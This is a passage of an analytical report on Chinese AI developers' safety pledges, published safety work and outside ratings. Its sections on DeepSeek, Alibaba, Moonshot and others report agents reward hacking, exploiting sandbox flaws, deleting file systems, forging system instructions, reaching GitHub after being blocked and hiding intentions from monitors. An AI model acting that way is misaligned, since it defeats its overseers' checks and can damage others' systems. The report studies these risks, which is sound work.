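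Red-teaming means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Singer writes that both pledges commit companies to red-teaming to identify severe threats, but the AIIA text doesn't mention severe threats in its commitment on testing. A company could keep that commitment by checking whether its model gives bad medical or legal advice, without testing whether it helps someone make a pathogen. The AIIA text also doesn't require outside testers, whereas the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) mentions independent evaluators and the signatories' home governments.

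An article on red-teaming that Baidu's security team had published a few months earlier, in April 2024, gives some idea of how a Chinese company might read the word. According to Concordia AI, the article mainly concerned content security and cited China's rules on generative AI. It also discussed OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 for biological misuse, so the team knew about the broader meaning.

The AIIA commitments are arguably more concrete than the Seoul ones on internal structures, because it's easier to check whether a company has named someone responsible for safety than whether it has assigned "sufficient resources". They are also more detailed on ordinary security. Signatories promise to look for tampering with training data, encrypt the data they hold, run regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins) and prepare for incidents. They also promise to take appropriate safety measures when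 they release open models, which the Seoul text doesn't specifically address. This matters in China because many of the leading models there are open-weight, but the word "appropriate" leaves the choice of measures to the company.

The Seoul rules on transparency contain a large exception. Signatories can withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or would reveal commercial secrets to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They are then supposed to share it with trusted bodies, such as their own government. Even so, they have to publish one document that others can read and compare, whereas an AIIA signatory can meet its transparency commitment through model documentation and terms of service.

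The Seoul text centres on thresholds, the points at which a severe risk would become intolerable. Each signatory has to define its thresholds, explain how it chose them, give specific examples, and monitor how close its models are to reaching them. If no safeguard can keep a model below a threshold, the company commits not to develop or deploy it. The closest equivalent in the AIIA text is a promise of "realistic" baselines, though the Chinese phrase in the 2025 version is closer to "baselines that meet actual needs". The AIIA text sets no consequence for crossing a baseline.

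Singer suggests that red lines may have seemed too restrictive when the government wanted AI to boost the economy and was still trying to reassure companies after its crackdown on the technology sector. Some people in Chinese industry went further as individuals. At a meeting of Chinese and foreign scientists in Beijing in March 2024, Z.ai's chief executive, Zhang Peng, and ByteDance's head of research, Li Hang, supported five red lines for AI: autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, help with weapons development, cyberattacks and deception. Li signed in a personal capacity. The pledge that both their companies signed that December includes none of the five as a limit.

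### Were the promises kept?

CAICT, which works closely with the AIIA, followed up on the Chinese pledge by asking signatories for details by 15 March 2025, including how they organised their safety teams and what data they used for safety evaluations. Concordia AI notes that CAICT referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks and encouraged companies to share their own risk evaluation methods. CAICT therefore seems to have wanted more from signatories than the pledge required.

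The public received much less detail. In July 2025, CAICT and the AIIA launched a website summarising 43 common practices for carrying out the commitments, but Concordia AI found that these were fairly generic and gave little insight into any individual company. CAICT also said it would use disclosure, testing and verification to put the revised framework into practice. Published test results for named companies would be much better evidence than summaries of what companies say they do.

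Z.ai seems to have acted on its promises, but outsiders can learn little about what it has done. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, rates companies partly by surveying them. In an evidence table from November 2025, it recorded that Z.ai had 20 to 30 technical staff in three teams working on evaluation, safety and the later stages of training (Future of Life Institute, 2025). If that's right, Z.ai has met the AIIA's commitment to have a safety team. But the teams had no websites and preferred not to disclose their mission and scope, which is hard to reconcile with the commitment on transparency.

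The Seoul commitments are easier to check because they required a public document by the Paris summit. Z.ai had nine months to publish one, but MiniMax and 01.AI had almost no time because they joined three days before the summit opened. METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, lists the results in *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. In its undated version, 12 of the 20 signatories have published a framework and two, IBM and Samsung, have published something narrower. All three Chinese companies are among the six that have published neither. In October 2025 Elmgren and colleagues likewise wrote that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments.

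The only contrary record is a table from the Future of Life Institute that lists Z.ai's framework as published, with implementation in progress. But the institute's November 2025 table shows no public framework from Z.ai, and neither does the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June 2026. The entry in the first table could reflect Z.ai's own account of a framework it hasn't released. The index doesn't cover MiniMax or 01.AI, so the evidence on them is older, and either could have published a framework since. As of late 2026, no Chinese signatory is known to have kept the central promise it made in Seoul.

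DeepSeek and Alibaba haven't published frameworks either, according to the index, but they never signed the Seoul commitments, and the AIIA commitments don't require one. The most detailed Chinese framework comes from Shanghai AI Lab, which wrote it with Concordia AI in 2025.

Some foreign signatories have also failed to publish a framework, including France's Mistral, America's Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, according to METR's list. Published frameworks can also lack substance. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found thresholds for dangerous capabilities, the main point of the Seoul text, in the policies of only nine developers. Still, most of the non-Chinese signatories published something, and none of the Chinese ones did.

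### Leaving the standards to the government

A common explanation is that Chinese companies see setting safety standards as the government's job. The expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index took this view of Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and criticised them for it. They thought the companies' ratings mostly reflected Chinese regulation rather than their own leadership, and that deferring entirely to official guidance amounted to "complete passivity" about the dangers of highly advanced AI. This is the reviewers' interpretation, and the companies haven't given this explanation themselves.

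According to the Future of Life Institute's November 2025 table, Z.ai has a written policy to promptly notify the competent authority, but no one else, if testing shows that a model exceeds its threshold for "unacceptable risk". Z.ai therefore seems to have some kind of threshold, as the Seoul commitments require, but to treat it as a matter between itself and the state. Z.ai promised more here than OpenAI, which at the time had no written requirement to notify any outside body in the same situation.

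The explanation also fits the AIIA pledge, which companies signed at the invitation of a body guided by the industry ministry. A company that has to satisfy the CAC before it can launch a chatbot may see little benefit in announcing extra limits, especially if officials might later choose different ones. The explanation is a weaker excuse for Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, which had promised foreign governments a public framework. More importantly, if companies wait for the regulator to set standards on weapons misuse and loss of control, which the filing process doesn't appear to cover, they can release a model without anyone having to decide what would make it too dangerous.

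Western companies have made the Seoul commitments a weaker model for Chinese companies, which could reasonably ask why they should bind themselves to promises that richer rivals have revised. The 2026 index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what their competitors do. The reviewers said that this had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also reported. xAI's framework from August 2025 was already loose, since it allowed that the benefits of releasing a model "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark".

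Even a weak public framework, though, gives researchers, customers and other governments a standard to hold a company to. Outsiders could criticise Anthropic for weakening its pledge because they could compare its new policy with the old one. If Z.ai raised its threshold for unacceptable risk, probably only the company and perhaps the regulator would know.

### From pledge to regulation

The best argument for taking the Chinese pledges seriously is that earlier ones turned into law. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups under CAICT officials made recommendations and drafted a joint pledge on self-discipline. Singer writes that these recommendations formed the basis of China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. If he is right, pledges without penalties can still have an effect, because officials use them to learn what companies will accept before writing binding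 rules.

In early February 2026, 13 Chinese companies signed a set of AIIA-led safety commitments for AI agents. After OpenClaw became popular, the AIIA began collecting good practice from cloud providers and running security tests, according to Concordia AI. Official standards for agents are already being prepared, so these commitments could become rules sooner than the 2019 pledge did. Working with cloud providers also lets the AIIA test the platforms on which many people run their agents, so it doesn't have to rely only on companies' promises.

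The same route is less promising for the most severe risks, because officials can only borrow what companies have already pledged, and the AIIA's general commitments contain no red lines and no point at which a company must stop.

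## What safety work do the leading Chinese developers do on their own models?

Any Chinese developer with a public chatbot has done some safety work, because the CAC's filing process requires it. Anything beyond that is mostly voluntary, and companies differ widely in how much they do and publish. The best-documented work in 2026 deals with agents that cheat during training. Companies have published far less about whether their models could help someone build a weapon or break into a network, though in the second half of 2026 Z.ai released a strong model in stages and Moonshot restricted the use of Kimi for offensive hacking.

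### How many developers publish safety evaluations?

Five out of ten leading developers do safety evaluations, according to a figure Labenz used on The Cognitive Revolution after his trip in July 2026. The figure probably comes from one of his listed sources, the 2026 edition of Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China*, which covers the year to June 2026. His show notes don't name the ten companies or explain what counted as a safety evaluation.

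Both choices could easily change the result. A company might publish a thorough evaluation of one model and nothing about the next three. Another might report only that its model refuses rude or illegal requests, which is a safety evaluation in the ordinary sense but gives no information about frontier risk. Counting only companies that publish tests for dangerous capabilities with every major release could give a number well below five.

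The figure also covers only what companies publish. All ten presumably test more than that, at least to pass the filing, so "five of ten" is best read as a rough measure of openness.

### DeepSeek's published and unpublished tests

In September 2025 DeepSeek published a broad safety evaluation of R1 with the *Nature* version of its R1 paper. It ran the model on six public safety benchmarks and on 1,120 questions of its own in Chinese and English. It also tested the model in other languages and against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

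DeepSeek judged R1's built-in safety to be moderate, roughly level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o. R1 did better when DeepSeek added the external risk control system that checks conversations in its own service. People who download R1's weights get only the built-in safety, unless they build a similar filter themselves.

These tests mostly measured whether R1 would produce harmful or biased answers. They didn't measure how much R1 could help a capable attacker who had got past its refusals. The South China Morning Post reported the same month that DeepSeek had also tested its models for frontier risks but hadn't published the results. Outsiders can't judge whether the frontier-risk tests were hard enough to find a dangerous ability, or what DeepSeek would have done if they had found one.

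A year later, the technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) had no section on safety evaluation. Its evaluation chapter covers reasoning, coding, cybersecurity, office tasks and vision. DeepSeek promises more stress-testing, but this would check whether the model still works reliably with very long inputs. Yet Tsinghua CISS names DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, and Z.ai's co-founder, Tang Jie, among the lab leaders who have recently emphasised safety evaluation and responsible deployment in public.

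The report does include three sets of results that a safety team would treat as measures of a dangerous capability. DeepSeek presents them as part of the model's performance. They show the percentage of hacking tasks that each model completed:

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4-Flash | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | Z.ai GLM-5.3 | Moonshot Kimi K3 | OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 76.7 | 88.1 | 84.5 | 80.0 | 84.5 |
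| SEC-Bench Pro | 30.9 | 62.8 | not given | not given | 74.3 |
| ExploitGym | 1.8 | 15.3 | 15.0 | not given | 33.7 |

DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored much higher than its earlier Flash model, especially on ExploitGym, where the score rose more than eightfold. V4.1-Flash still completed fewer than half as many ExploitGym tasks as GPT-5.6 Sol, and its CyberGym score may overstate its ability, since DeepSeek caught the model looking for shortcuts on that benchmark. DeepSeek still claimed a new state of the art in cybersecurity among open-source models.

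DeepSeek acknowledged that these skills are "dual-use" and encouraged people to use them responsibly, such as for defensive research and fixing vulnerabilities. I don't expect this appeal to have much effect on criminals. DeepSeek released the weights for anyone to download, and its discussion of the results describes no safeguard against misuse and no score at which it would have withheld the weights.

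### How DeepSeek tries to stop its agents cheating

DeepSeek is much more forthcoming about reward hacking, which is cheating by an AI system in training or testing. Developers train agents by reinforcement learning, in which an agent attempts a task many times, an automatic check scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is only a proxy for what the developer wants, so an agent can raise it in ways nobody intended.

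Alex Colville recalls the best-known example, from 2016, in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*. OpenAI researchers used points to reward an agent in a boat-racing game. It scored higher than humans by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same three targets, without finishing the race.

Coding agents do something similar. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report from the phone maker Xiaomi, describes agents that had to fix bugs in existing software. One installed another version of the program to read its source code, and another downloaded a file from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A copied fix can pass the automatic tests, so training would reward the agent for looking up the answer.

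Reward hacking is a safety problem as well as a nuisance, because models that are better at it can cheat in more damaging ways. OpenAI identified reward hacking as a primary driver of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, also cites an experiment by Anthropic. In that experiment, a model that learned to reward hack became far more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research.

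DeepSeek trains its agents in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments, and V4.1 needed millions of them at once. The company frequently saw agents try to reward hack or crash the environment by accident. Some exploited recently disclosed flaws in Linux software, or obtained leaked answers from the services that supply software packages. Others deleted critical programs and even whole file systems. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes countermeasures at four points:

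1. **Building the task.** One agent sets up a coding task and removes traces of the solution. Several others attempt it, and a separate inspection agent reads their attempts and looks for ways to cheat. If it finds a fault, a repair agent fixes the task and sends it back for checking.
2. **Confining the agent.** Each sandbox has its own security profile, which restricts what programs inside it can do, and detailed rules about which network connections they can make.
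3. **Responding to damage.** If an agent crashes its environment, DeepSeek counts the attempt as a failure and sends a "repercussion" signal to the training system.
4. **Testing the finished model.** DeepSeek restricts internet access, removes the recorded history of code changes, and clears out stored files that might contain answers.

DeepSeek admits that the last set of precautions didn't fully work. During testing on CyberGym, its model still took apart core packages of the Ubuntu operating system to find vulnerabilities. The company urges other researchers to pay particular attention to such behaviour when they design benchmarks.

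Most of these measures make cheating harder without making the model less inclined to cheat. Rogero finds general agreement that harder-to-exploit environments reduce reward hacking, but also that agents often escalate when an easy exploit is blocked. The repercussion signal comes closer to changing the agent's behaviour, since training should make crashes less common if they lower the score, but it might also favour agents that cheat without breaking anything. In a related case, OpenAI researchers found that models trained against a monitor of their written reasoning could learn to hide their intentions while still hacking.

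Xiaomi also tried to change the model's tendencies. It added alignment data (examples meant to steer behaviour) in the middle stage of training. It then had a "hack agent" attack the training environments, closed the gaps it found, and ran the agent again. Xiaomi also explicitly instructed its agents not to look up existing solutions, but this probably helps less than one would hope. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, a model's rate of reward hacking was 80% both with and without the instruction "Please do not cheat".

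The companies have a strong commercial reason to do this work. An agent that copies answers learns less from its training, and one that deletes its file system wastes expensive computing time. The work is just as useful for safety, and might not get done without that commercial reason. But a company that is good at containing its agents may not have put similar effort into preventing biological misuse, where a failure wouldn't interfere with training.

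DeepSeek's experiments with teams of agents show the limits of this safety work. A lead agent creates teammates, gives them tasks and exchanges messages with them, and training gives extra reward for delegating and communicating. The results cover only how well and how quickly the teams completed software tasks. They don't cover whether teams cheat more than single agents or are harder to monitor. Both questions matter because OpenAI's agents had passed messages and coordinated through an internal software system before they attacked Hugging Face.

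### Z.ai: outside tests and a staged release

Z.ai says it uses NetEase, an internet company better known for games, to test its models for dangerous capabilities. This is the clearest case of a Chinese developer using an outside tester for that purpose. Outside testing is an improvement on a developer testing its own models, though Z.ai is NetEase's customer. The arrangement would be more convincing if Z.ai published which capabilities NetEase tests for, how hard it tries to elicit them, and whether a result has ever delayed a launch.

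The Future of Life Institute credits Z.ai with some safety research built into its products, some meaningful infrastructure for responding to incidents, and measures against threats from models that staff use internally. These models can do damage inside a company's own network before any customer sees them, so the risk is easy to overlook. Z.ai was also the only one of the three Chinese companies in the institute's 2026 index to answer its survey.

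In September 2026, Concordia AI reported that Z.ai had released its GLM-5.3 model in stages. In a staged release, a developer widens access gradually, for example by offering the model to selected testers or through its own service before publishing the weights. This is especially valuable for an open-weight model, because the developer can still fix a problem or withdraw the model before anyone downloads a copy.

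How much the staged release achieved depends on what Z.ai did between the steps and whether bad findings could have stopped the last one. DeepSeek's September report already lists GLM-5.3 among open-source models, so Z.ai seems to have delayed the open release, not abandoned it. GLM-5.3 and V4.1-Flash performed almost equally on ExploitGym in DeepSeek's figures. Two companies with similarly capable models therefore seem to have taken different approaches within weeks of each other, which suggests that release decisions are still largely up to the developer.

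Z.ai also published a list of software vulnerabilities that GLM-5.3 had found, and claimed that all of them were already public. According to Colville, the list then disappeared from the company's website, where Z.ai now says it will publish future findings through state vulnerability databases. Beijing has rules on how companies disclose such flaws, and there are good reasons not to publish one before it is fixed. But a list of known flaws gave outsiders a rare way to see what the model could do in practice, and its removal makes GLM-5.3's hacking ability harder to track.

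### Moonshot: limits on hacking with Kimi

Moonshot is the main developer missing from the AIIA's safety pledge, but it has taken at least one step that the pledge didn't require. At the end of October 2026, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed offensive cyber use of Kimi. About three months earlier, Moonshot had launched Kimi K3, which Axios said had "erased America's AI lead", and announced a plan to release the model's weights.

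In July, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* defended Moonshot's plan to publish the model's weights. It argued that K3 was not at the frontier, by Moonshot's account, so it probably lacked dangerous hacking ability and publishing the weights carried little risk. The article predicted that Chinese models would reach a dangerous level within about six months and that Chinese companies would soon stop releasing the weights of their best models.

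By September, the first part of that argument already looked weaker. K3 scored 80% on CyberGym, close to GPT-5.6 Sol's 84.5%. However, the models in DeepSeek's comparison differ least on that benchmark, and DeepSeek gives no ExploitGym score for K3. The prediction about weights hasn't come true yet either. DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash with open weights, and it scores higher than K3. *Red Lines* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, counted at least seven Chinese developers that release highly capable open-weight models.

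Moonshot can enforce its limits on Kimi much better in its own app than on downloaded copies, so the limits will mostly stop people who use Kimi as a service. Those people probably include many less skilled attackers, so the limits may still prevent some harm.

Moonshot has written candidly about trouble in training. In early tests, K3 sometimes crashed the company's systems because more capable agents "explore more aggressively". Colville points out that Moonshot didn't mention any tendency to leave the sandbox in search of answers. Frontier Security, an American start-up, saw K3 do this in August. It ran the model in a badly configured sandbox that allowed access to a few websites, and K3 went straight to GitHub.

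### ByteDance: a safety department that grew out of a data team

ByteDance's main reported step was to form a department for AI data and safety. TechNode, a site that covers Chinese technology, reported the change in 2026. The department has the same rank as Seed, which develops ByteDance's models, and Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. Its head is Wang Yinglei, a former TikTok executive who oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming.

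A department at that level could have real influence, since its head doesn't have to go through the people who build the models. But the reported details are all about data. The unit reportedly grew out of a global data team, set up by ByteDance in 2023, that served TikTok, Seed and Dola, the overseas version of Doubao. Its reported tasks are finding and cleaning data, generating synthetic data, setting standards and checking quality.

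Some data work is also safety work, because a team that controls the training data is the obvious one to remove the weapons material that TC260 wants kept out. The same team could also filter out personal information or politically forbidden text, which ByteDance needs to do anyway, or improve the data so that Doubao answers better. Wang's background suggests experience with harmful content on large platforms, which is useful for content safety but less so for testing whether an agent resists shutdown. On the reported facts, I think the department is a sign that ByteDance ranks data and content safety highly, but very weak evidence about frontier risk.

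### Alibaba, Tencent and MiniMax

At Alibaba, the team that makes Qwen handles safety in the model itself, and the company's security team adds a second layer, according to the Future of Life Institute. These layers correspond to refusals trained into a model and filters around a service. In 2025 the Qwen team also released Qwen3Guard, a family of open-weight guard models that outside developers can use as filters. They classify questions and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Anyone who runs Qwen on their own servers can leave these filters out, including someone who wants to misuse the model.

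Alibaba has written unusually frankly about reward hacking. In early 2026 the Qwen team blocked some of the ways its coding agents could reach GitHub, and found that the agents tried other commands to get round this. The team also compared training with and without a tool to prevent this cheating, and Rogero treats the results as evidence that successful cheating reinforces itself. In a second paper, from June, Alibaba researchers concluded that developers can't simply patch the problem, because it inevitably follows from training hard towards an imperfect goal. Monitoring for particular patterns of hacking and penalising them reduced the hacking but didn't eliminate it.

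In late September, Alibaba's AI business group tested its newest model, Qwen3.8, against models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Z.ai. Colville reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most inclined to try to leave the sandbox to find answers, but Qwen3.8 also tried. The researchers didn't measure whether any attempts succeeded. Alibaba has an interest in ranking a rival last, so someone else should repeat the test. Alibaba still deserves credit for publishing a weakness of its own flagship. The Future of Life Institute had already found the company more open than its peers about misalignment, meaning a model's tendency to pursue something other than what people intended.

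Tencent's most visible contribution is AI-Infra-Guard, an open-source program for testing other people's systems. The company's Zhuque Lab maintains it, and it scans AI software for security holes and tests models with jailbreak prompts. The program fits Tencent's long experience in cybersecurity, but it is little evidence of what safety work the company does on its own Hunyuan models before release.

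MiniMax is the most opaque of the developers that Colville compared. In its posts about its M2 and M3 models, it openly discusses reward hacking in writing mathematical proofs and in creating realistic chatbots. The second is important for MiniMax, which makes companion apps, because an agent that learns to score well with the automatic judge may not be good for the user. But MiniMax does not say in these posts whether its agents have tried to escape their sandboxes. Since Xiaomi, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba have all reported agents going outside their sandboxes to look for answers, I think it is more likely that MiniMax has seen this and not published it than that its agents are an exception.

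ChinaTalk notes that SenseTime has signed a cooperation agreement with RealAI, a safety testing firm. Such agreements can cover anything from a joint press release to regular adversarial testing of unreleased models.

### What outsiders can't see

Nearly everything known about these developers' safety work comes from the developers themselves. They choose which tests to publish, usually in technical papers meant mainly to show how good a model is. Readers can learn that DeepSeek's agents deleted file systems, but not who at DeepSeek could have stopped the release of V4.1-Flash or whether anyone argued for stopping it.

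This makes comparisons between companies risky. DeepSeek looks alarming because it has published so much. Colville writes that its model tried to forge official system instructions, brought down internal systems, and reached GitHub by other channels after the company had denied it access. MiniMax may have had the same problems, or worse. If readers punish DeepSeek for its candour, other companies will conclude that it is better to keep quiet.

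Serious incidents are even harder to learn about. Colville found no Chinese technical paper that disclosed an agent breaking through a properly secured sandbox or causing a cybersecurity incident at another organisation, and no outside evaluator who had produced evidence of such an incident. That is mildly reassuring, but DeepSeek's account leaves it unclear whether its agents broke through a properly secured sandbox. One of the flaws they exploited was in AppArmor, the Linux security tool that DeepSeek uses to confine them, and DeepSeek doesn't explain how far they got.

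If an agent did escape, the public might not hear of it. Under measures from 2025, Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but neither they nor the victims have to tell the public. American federal law doesn't generally require public disclosure either. In the OpenAI case, Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the break-in first, and OpenAI published its account afterwards. Colville thinks disclosure by either the victim or the developer is less reliable in China, where public information about accidents and emergencies has declined under Xi.

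Employees are the other usual source of information, and they have little protection. The Future of Life Institute urged Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek to establish and publicise whistleblowing policies. It found no clear channel at Z.ai, which it otherwise considered the most transparent of the three. An engineer who thought a test result had been ignored would have to tell a manager, go to a regulator or say nothing.

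DeepSeek's reported frontier-risk tests suggest that companies sometimes do more safety work than they publish, and regulators may see results that foreigners never will. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether a company that publishes nothing about its safety work is careful or careless.

### Is it unfair to judge Chinese companies by Western standards?

In February 2026, industry insiders argued that Chinese companies were reducing the risks of AI in their own way and that people shouldn't judge them by Western standards, according to The Star's *Chinese AI firms defend safety practices, push back on Western criticism*. Chinese developers also stressed the importance of cultural context.

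This is a reasonable defence on content safety. Countries differ on what counts as offensive, or as dangerous advice about family and health, so a benchmark written in English for American users may give misleading results for a chatbot made for Chinese users. Chinese companies also have to obey Chinese law, even where foreigners object to it. And some of their safety work is in the filters and monitoring around a model, which a test of the weights alone would miss.

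Labenz guesses in The Cognitive Revolution that a company might seem to overstep the government's role by publishing its own standard. That would explain why a company has no public policy on when to stop, but not why it doesn't publish test results, which don't set a standard.

The defence is much weaker on frontier risk. A pathogen or malware does the same damage whatever the culture of the company whose model helped make it, and people all over the world download Chinese weights. Chinese and American engineers also describe the problems with agents in much the same terms and use many of the same remedies. DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash to work inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and compared its scores with those of Claude and GPT models. A company that accepts shared benchmarks for how well its models hack can't easily object to shared benchmarks for how safely it handles that ability.

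Some of the critics and standards are Chinese. Zeng Yi, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, is one of the seven experts who grade companies for the Future of Life Institute. Most of these companies signed the AIIA's commitments, which call for disclosure of a model's risks and limits. TC260's latest framework warns about models that break out of test environments. A Chinese critic could use those two documents alone to ask why DeepSeek's report on a model with record hacking scores has no safety evaluation.

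The insiders may still be right that companies do more safety work than foreigners credit them with. The most convincing evidence would be accounts of what the companies tested, what went wrong and what they changed, like those DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Alibaba have already published about reward hacking. These three didn't wait for a government standard, and there is no obvious cultural reason why they couldn't publish the same for computer hacking, or a careful summary for biological misuse.

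## How do Chinese companies and models score in outside assessments?

Chinese AI companies get low marks from outside assessors, though xAI in America and Mistral in France do about as badly. The Future of Life Institute grades what companies do about safety, and Concordia AI tests their models. Both put Anthropic and OpenAI ahead of the Chinese developers, but find a much less clear difference between Chinese developers and other foreign developers. CAICT has also published tests of Chinese coding models, but without saying which model got which result.

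### How the AI Safety Index works

The Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators for the Summer 2026 edition of its AI Safety Index. One indicator is whether a company runs human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people cause harm. Others cover whistleblower protection and a model's scores on public safety benchmarks. The indicators fall into six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

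Seven experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, deciding for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 1.0 for a D, 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F). It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get an overall score. A company that got a D, a D- and an F from three reviewers for its safety framework, for example, would score about 0.57 in that domain. xAI's 0.65 became an F although it is closer to a D-, so the institute seems to round down when it converts scores back to letters.

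| Company | Overall score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | C- | D- |
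| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded | F | F | F |

The Chinese companies did best on current harms, the domain that includes benchmark results. Reviewers found that Alibaba did better on benchmarks than they had expected. All three Chinese companies failed on existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling future systems that match or exceed human abilities. Meta, xAI and Mistral also failed, and Anthropic and OpenAI each got only a D+.

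Two of the three Chinese companies' grades have fallen since December 2025, Z.ai's from D to D- and DeepSeek's from D to F. OpenAI and xAI also fell, and only Meta rose. Changes in the grading may explain part of this, since the institute added two indicators, on major incidents and military use, and a new reviewer joined the panel.

Z.ai's F for risk assessment is a little puzzling because the Future of Life Institute had credited the company in December with sharing more about how it assesses risks. Six months later, reviewers found little or nothing to assess. The domain covers each company's current flagship model, so Z.ai's disclosures about earlier models may no longer have counted.

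The index also covers only a small part of the Chinese industry. ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Moonshot and MiniMax have no grades. DeepSeek had dropped out of the top ten on the leaderboard used to choose companies, but the institute kept it for one more edition. The reviewers used evidence up to 3 June 2026, so they couldn't consider Z.ai's staged release of GLM-5.3 or Moonshot's limits on hacking.

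### Grading companies that publish little

The institute relies on public documents and a 35-question survey it emailed to the companies in April 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, and all five scored higher than the four companies that didn't.

This pattern probably arises because companies with good practices have more to gain from describing them, and because a reply gives reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have. Answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators. But replying can't have raised Z.ai's score much, because it finished only 0.01 ahead of Alibaba, which didn't reply.

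Some of the other indicators also suit Western companies better. Reviewers judged information sharing partly by whether a company had reported to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process or signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. A Chinese company has less reason to join such schemes, and not joining them is weak evidence about how carefully it tests its models.

The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules in each domain, including why companies treat some voluntary standards as binding in practice. It also acknowledges that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary commitments partly because their regulators expect different things of them. Each reviewer decided how much allowance to make for these differences.

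Missing evidence caused the most trouble in the governance grades. Alibaba received a D- even though reviewers said it had retaliated against a whistleblower in a sexual assault case, while Z.ai received an F with no reported retaliation. Some reviewers thought there was not much to evaluate at Z.ai and DeepSeek, while others gave some weight to the lack of reported incidents. A clean record means little at a company where employees have no clear way to report a problem, but Z.ai's lower grade doesn't mean that it treats its employees worse than Alibaba does.

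The scoring also favours companies that publish a lot. The institute can't verify what companies say about themselves and assumes that their official reports are truthful. A company with well-written policies that it doesn't follow could therefore score better than a careful company that publishes nothing.

The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 and found published safety results for only 31, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of the 31 had a result available by launch day. SemiAnalysis counted any specific result for a named model, including ordinary tests of refusals or toxicity, but not a company's general statement that it had tested the model. No major Chinese developer had published dangerous-capability tests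 of a frontier text model that covered all three of hacking, biology and loss of control.

The 3.6% figure makes Chinese companies look worse than a count of companies would. Labenz's figure, that five of ten leading developers do safety evaluations, could also be right, because a company that tests one model out of a hundred would count as one of the five. Many of the 857 releases from the nine companies are presumably small or specialised variants that nobody would expect to come with a full safety report. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies, which have published safety reports for some of their major models but release minor models too.

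An F for risk assessment is therefore best read as a lack of public evidence, which is still a failing in a company whose models people around the world can download.

The institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, so it isn't a neutral observer, as Axios pointed out. Its views show most clearly in its decision to make existential safety a sixth of the overall score. Dropping that domain probably wouldn't help Chinese companies catch up, though, because it was also the lowest-scoring domain for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

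### Concordia AI's tests of models

Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitor tests companies' models, so it depends much less on what the companies publish. Concordia AI launched it in late 2025 to cover 15 leading developers in China and abroad, and described it as the first platform of its kind in China to focus on catastrophic risks. The risks it assesses are hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control.

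Concordia AI gives each model a Capability Score and a Safety Score in each of these four areas. The Capability Score measures dangerous knowledge and skill, such as how well a model finds software vulnerabilities or corrects errors in a biology protocol. The Safety Score measures how well the model refuses harmful requests and resists jailbreaks and, for loss of control, also whether it is honest. The Risk Index combines the two scores and is highest for a model that is very capable and poorly safeguarded.

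Concordia AI picks out the models that are most worrying for their level of ability, which it calls the Risk Pareto Frontier. A model belongs there if no other model is both more capable and less safe. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Model A scores 80 for capability and 50 for safety in biology, Model B scores 70 and 60, and Model C scores 60 and 30. A belongs because no other model is more capable, and C belongs because the more capable models are both safer. B doesn't belong because A is more capable and less safe.

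A model can become riskier without its safeguards getting worse. If Model A's developer raised its capability from 80 to 90 and left its safety at 50, the model would be more dangerous even though it refused just as many requests as before. Concordia AI found roughly this pattern in its first report, which covered the third quarter of 2025. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were far more capable than other models but about equally safe, and they made up most of the Risk Pareto Frontier.

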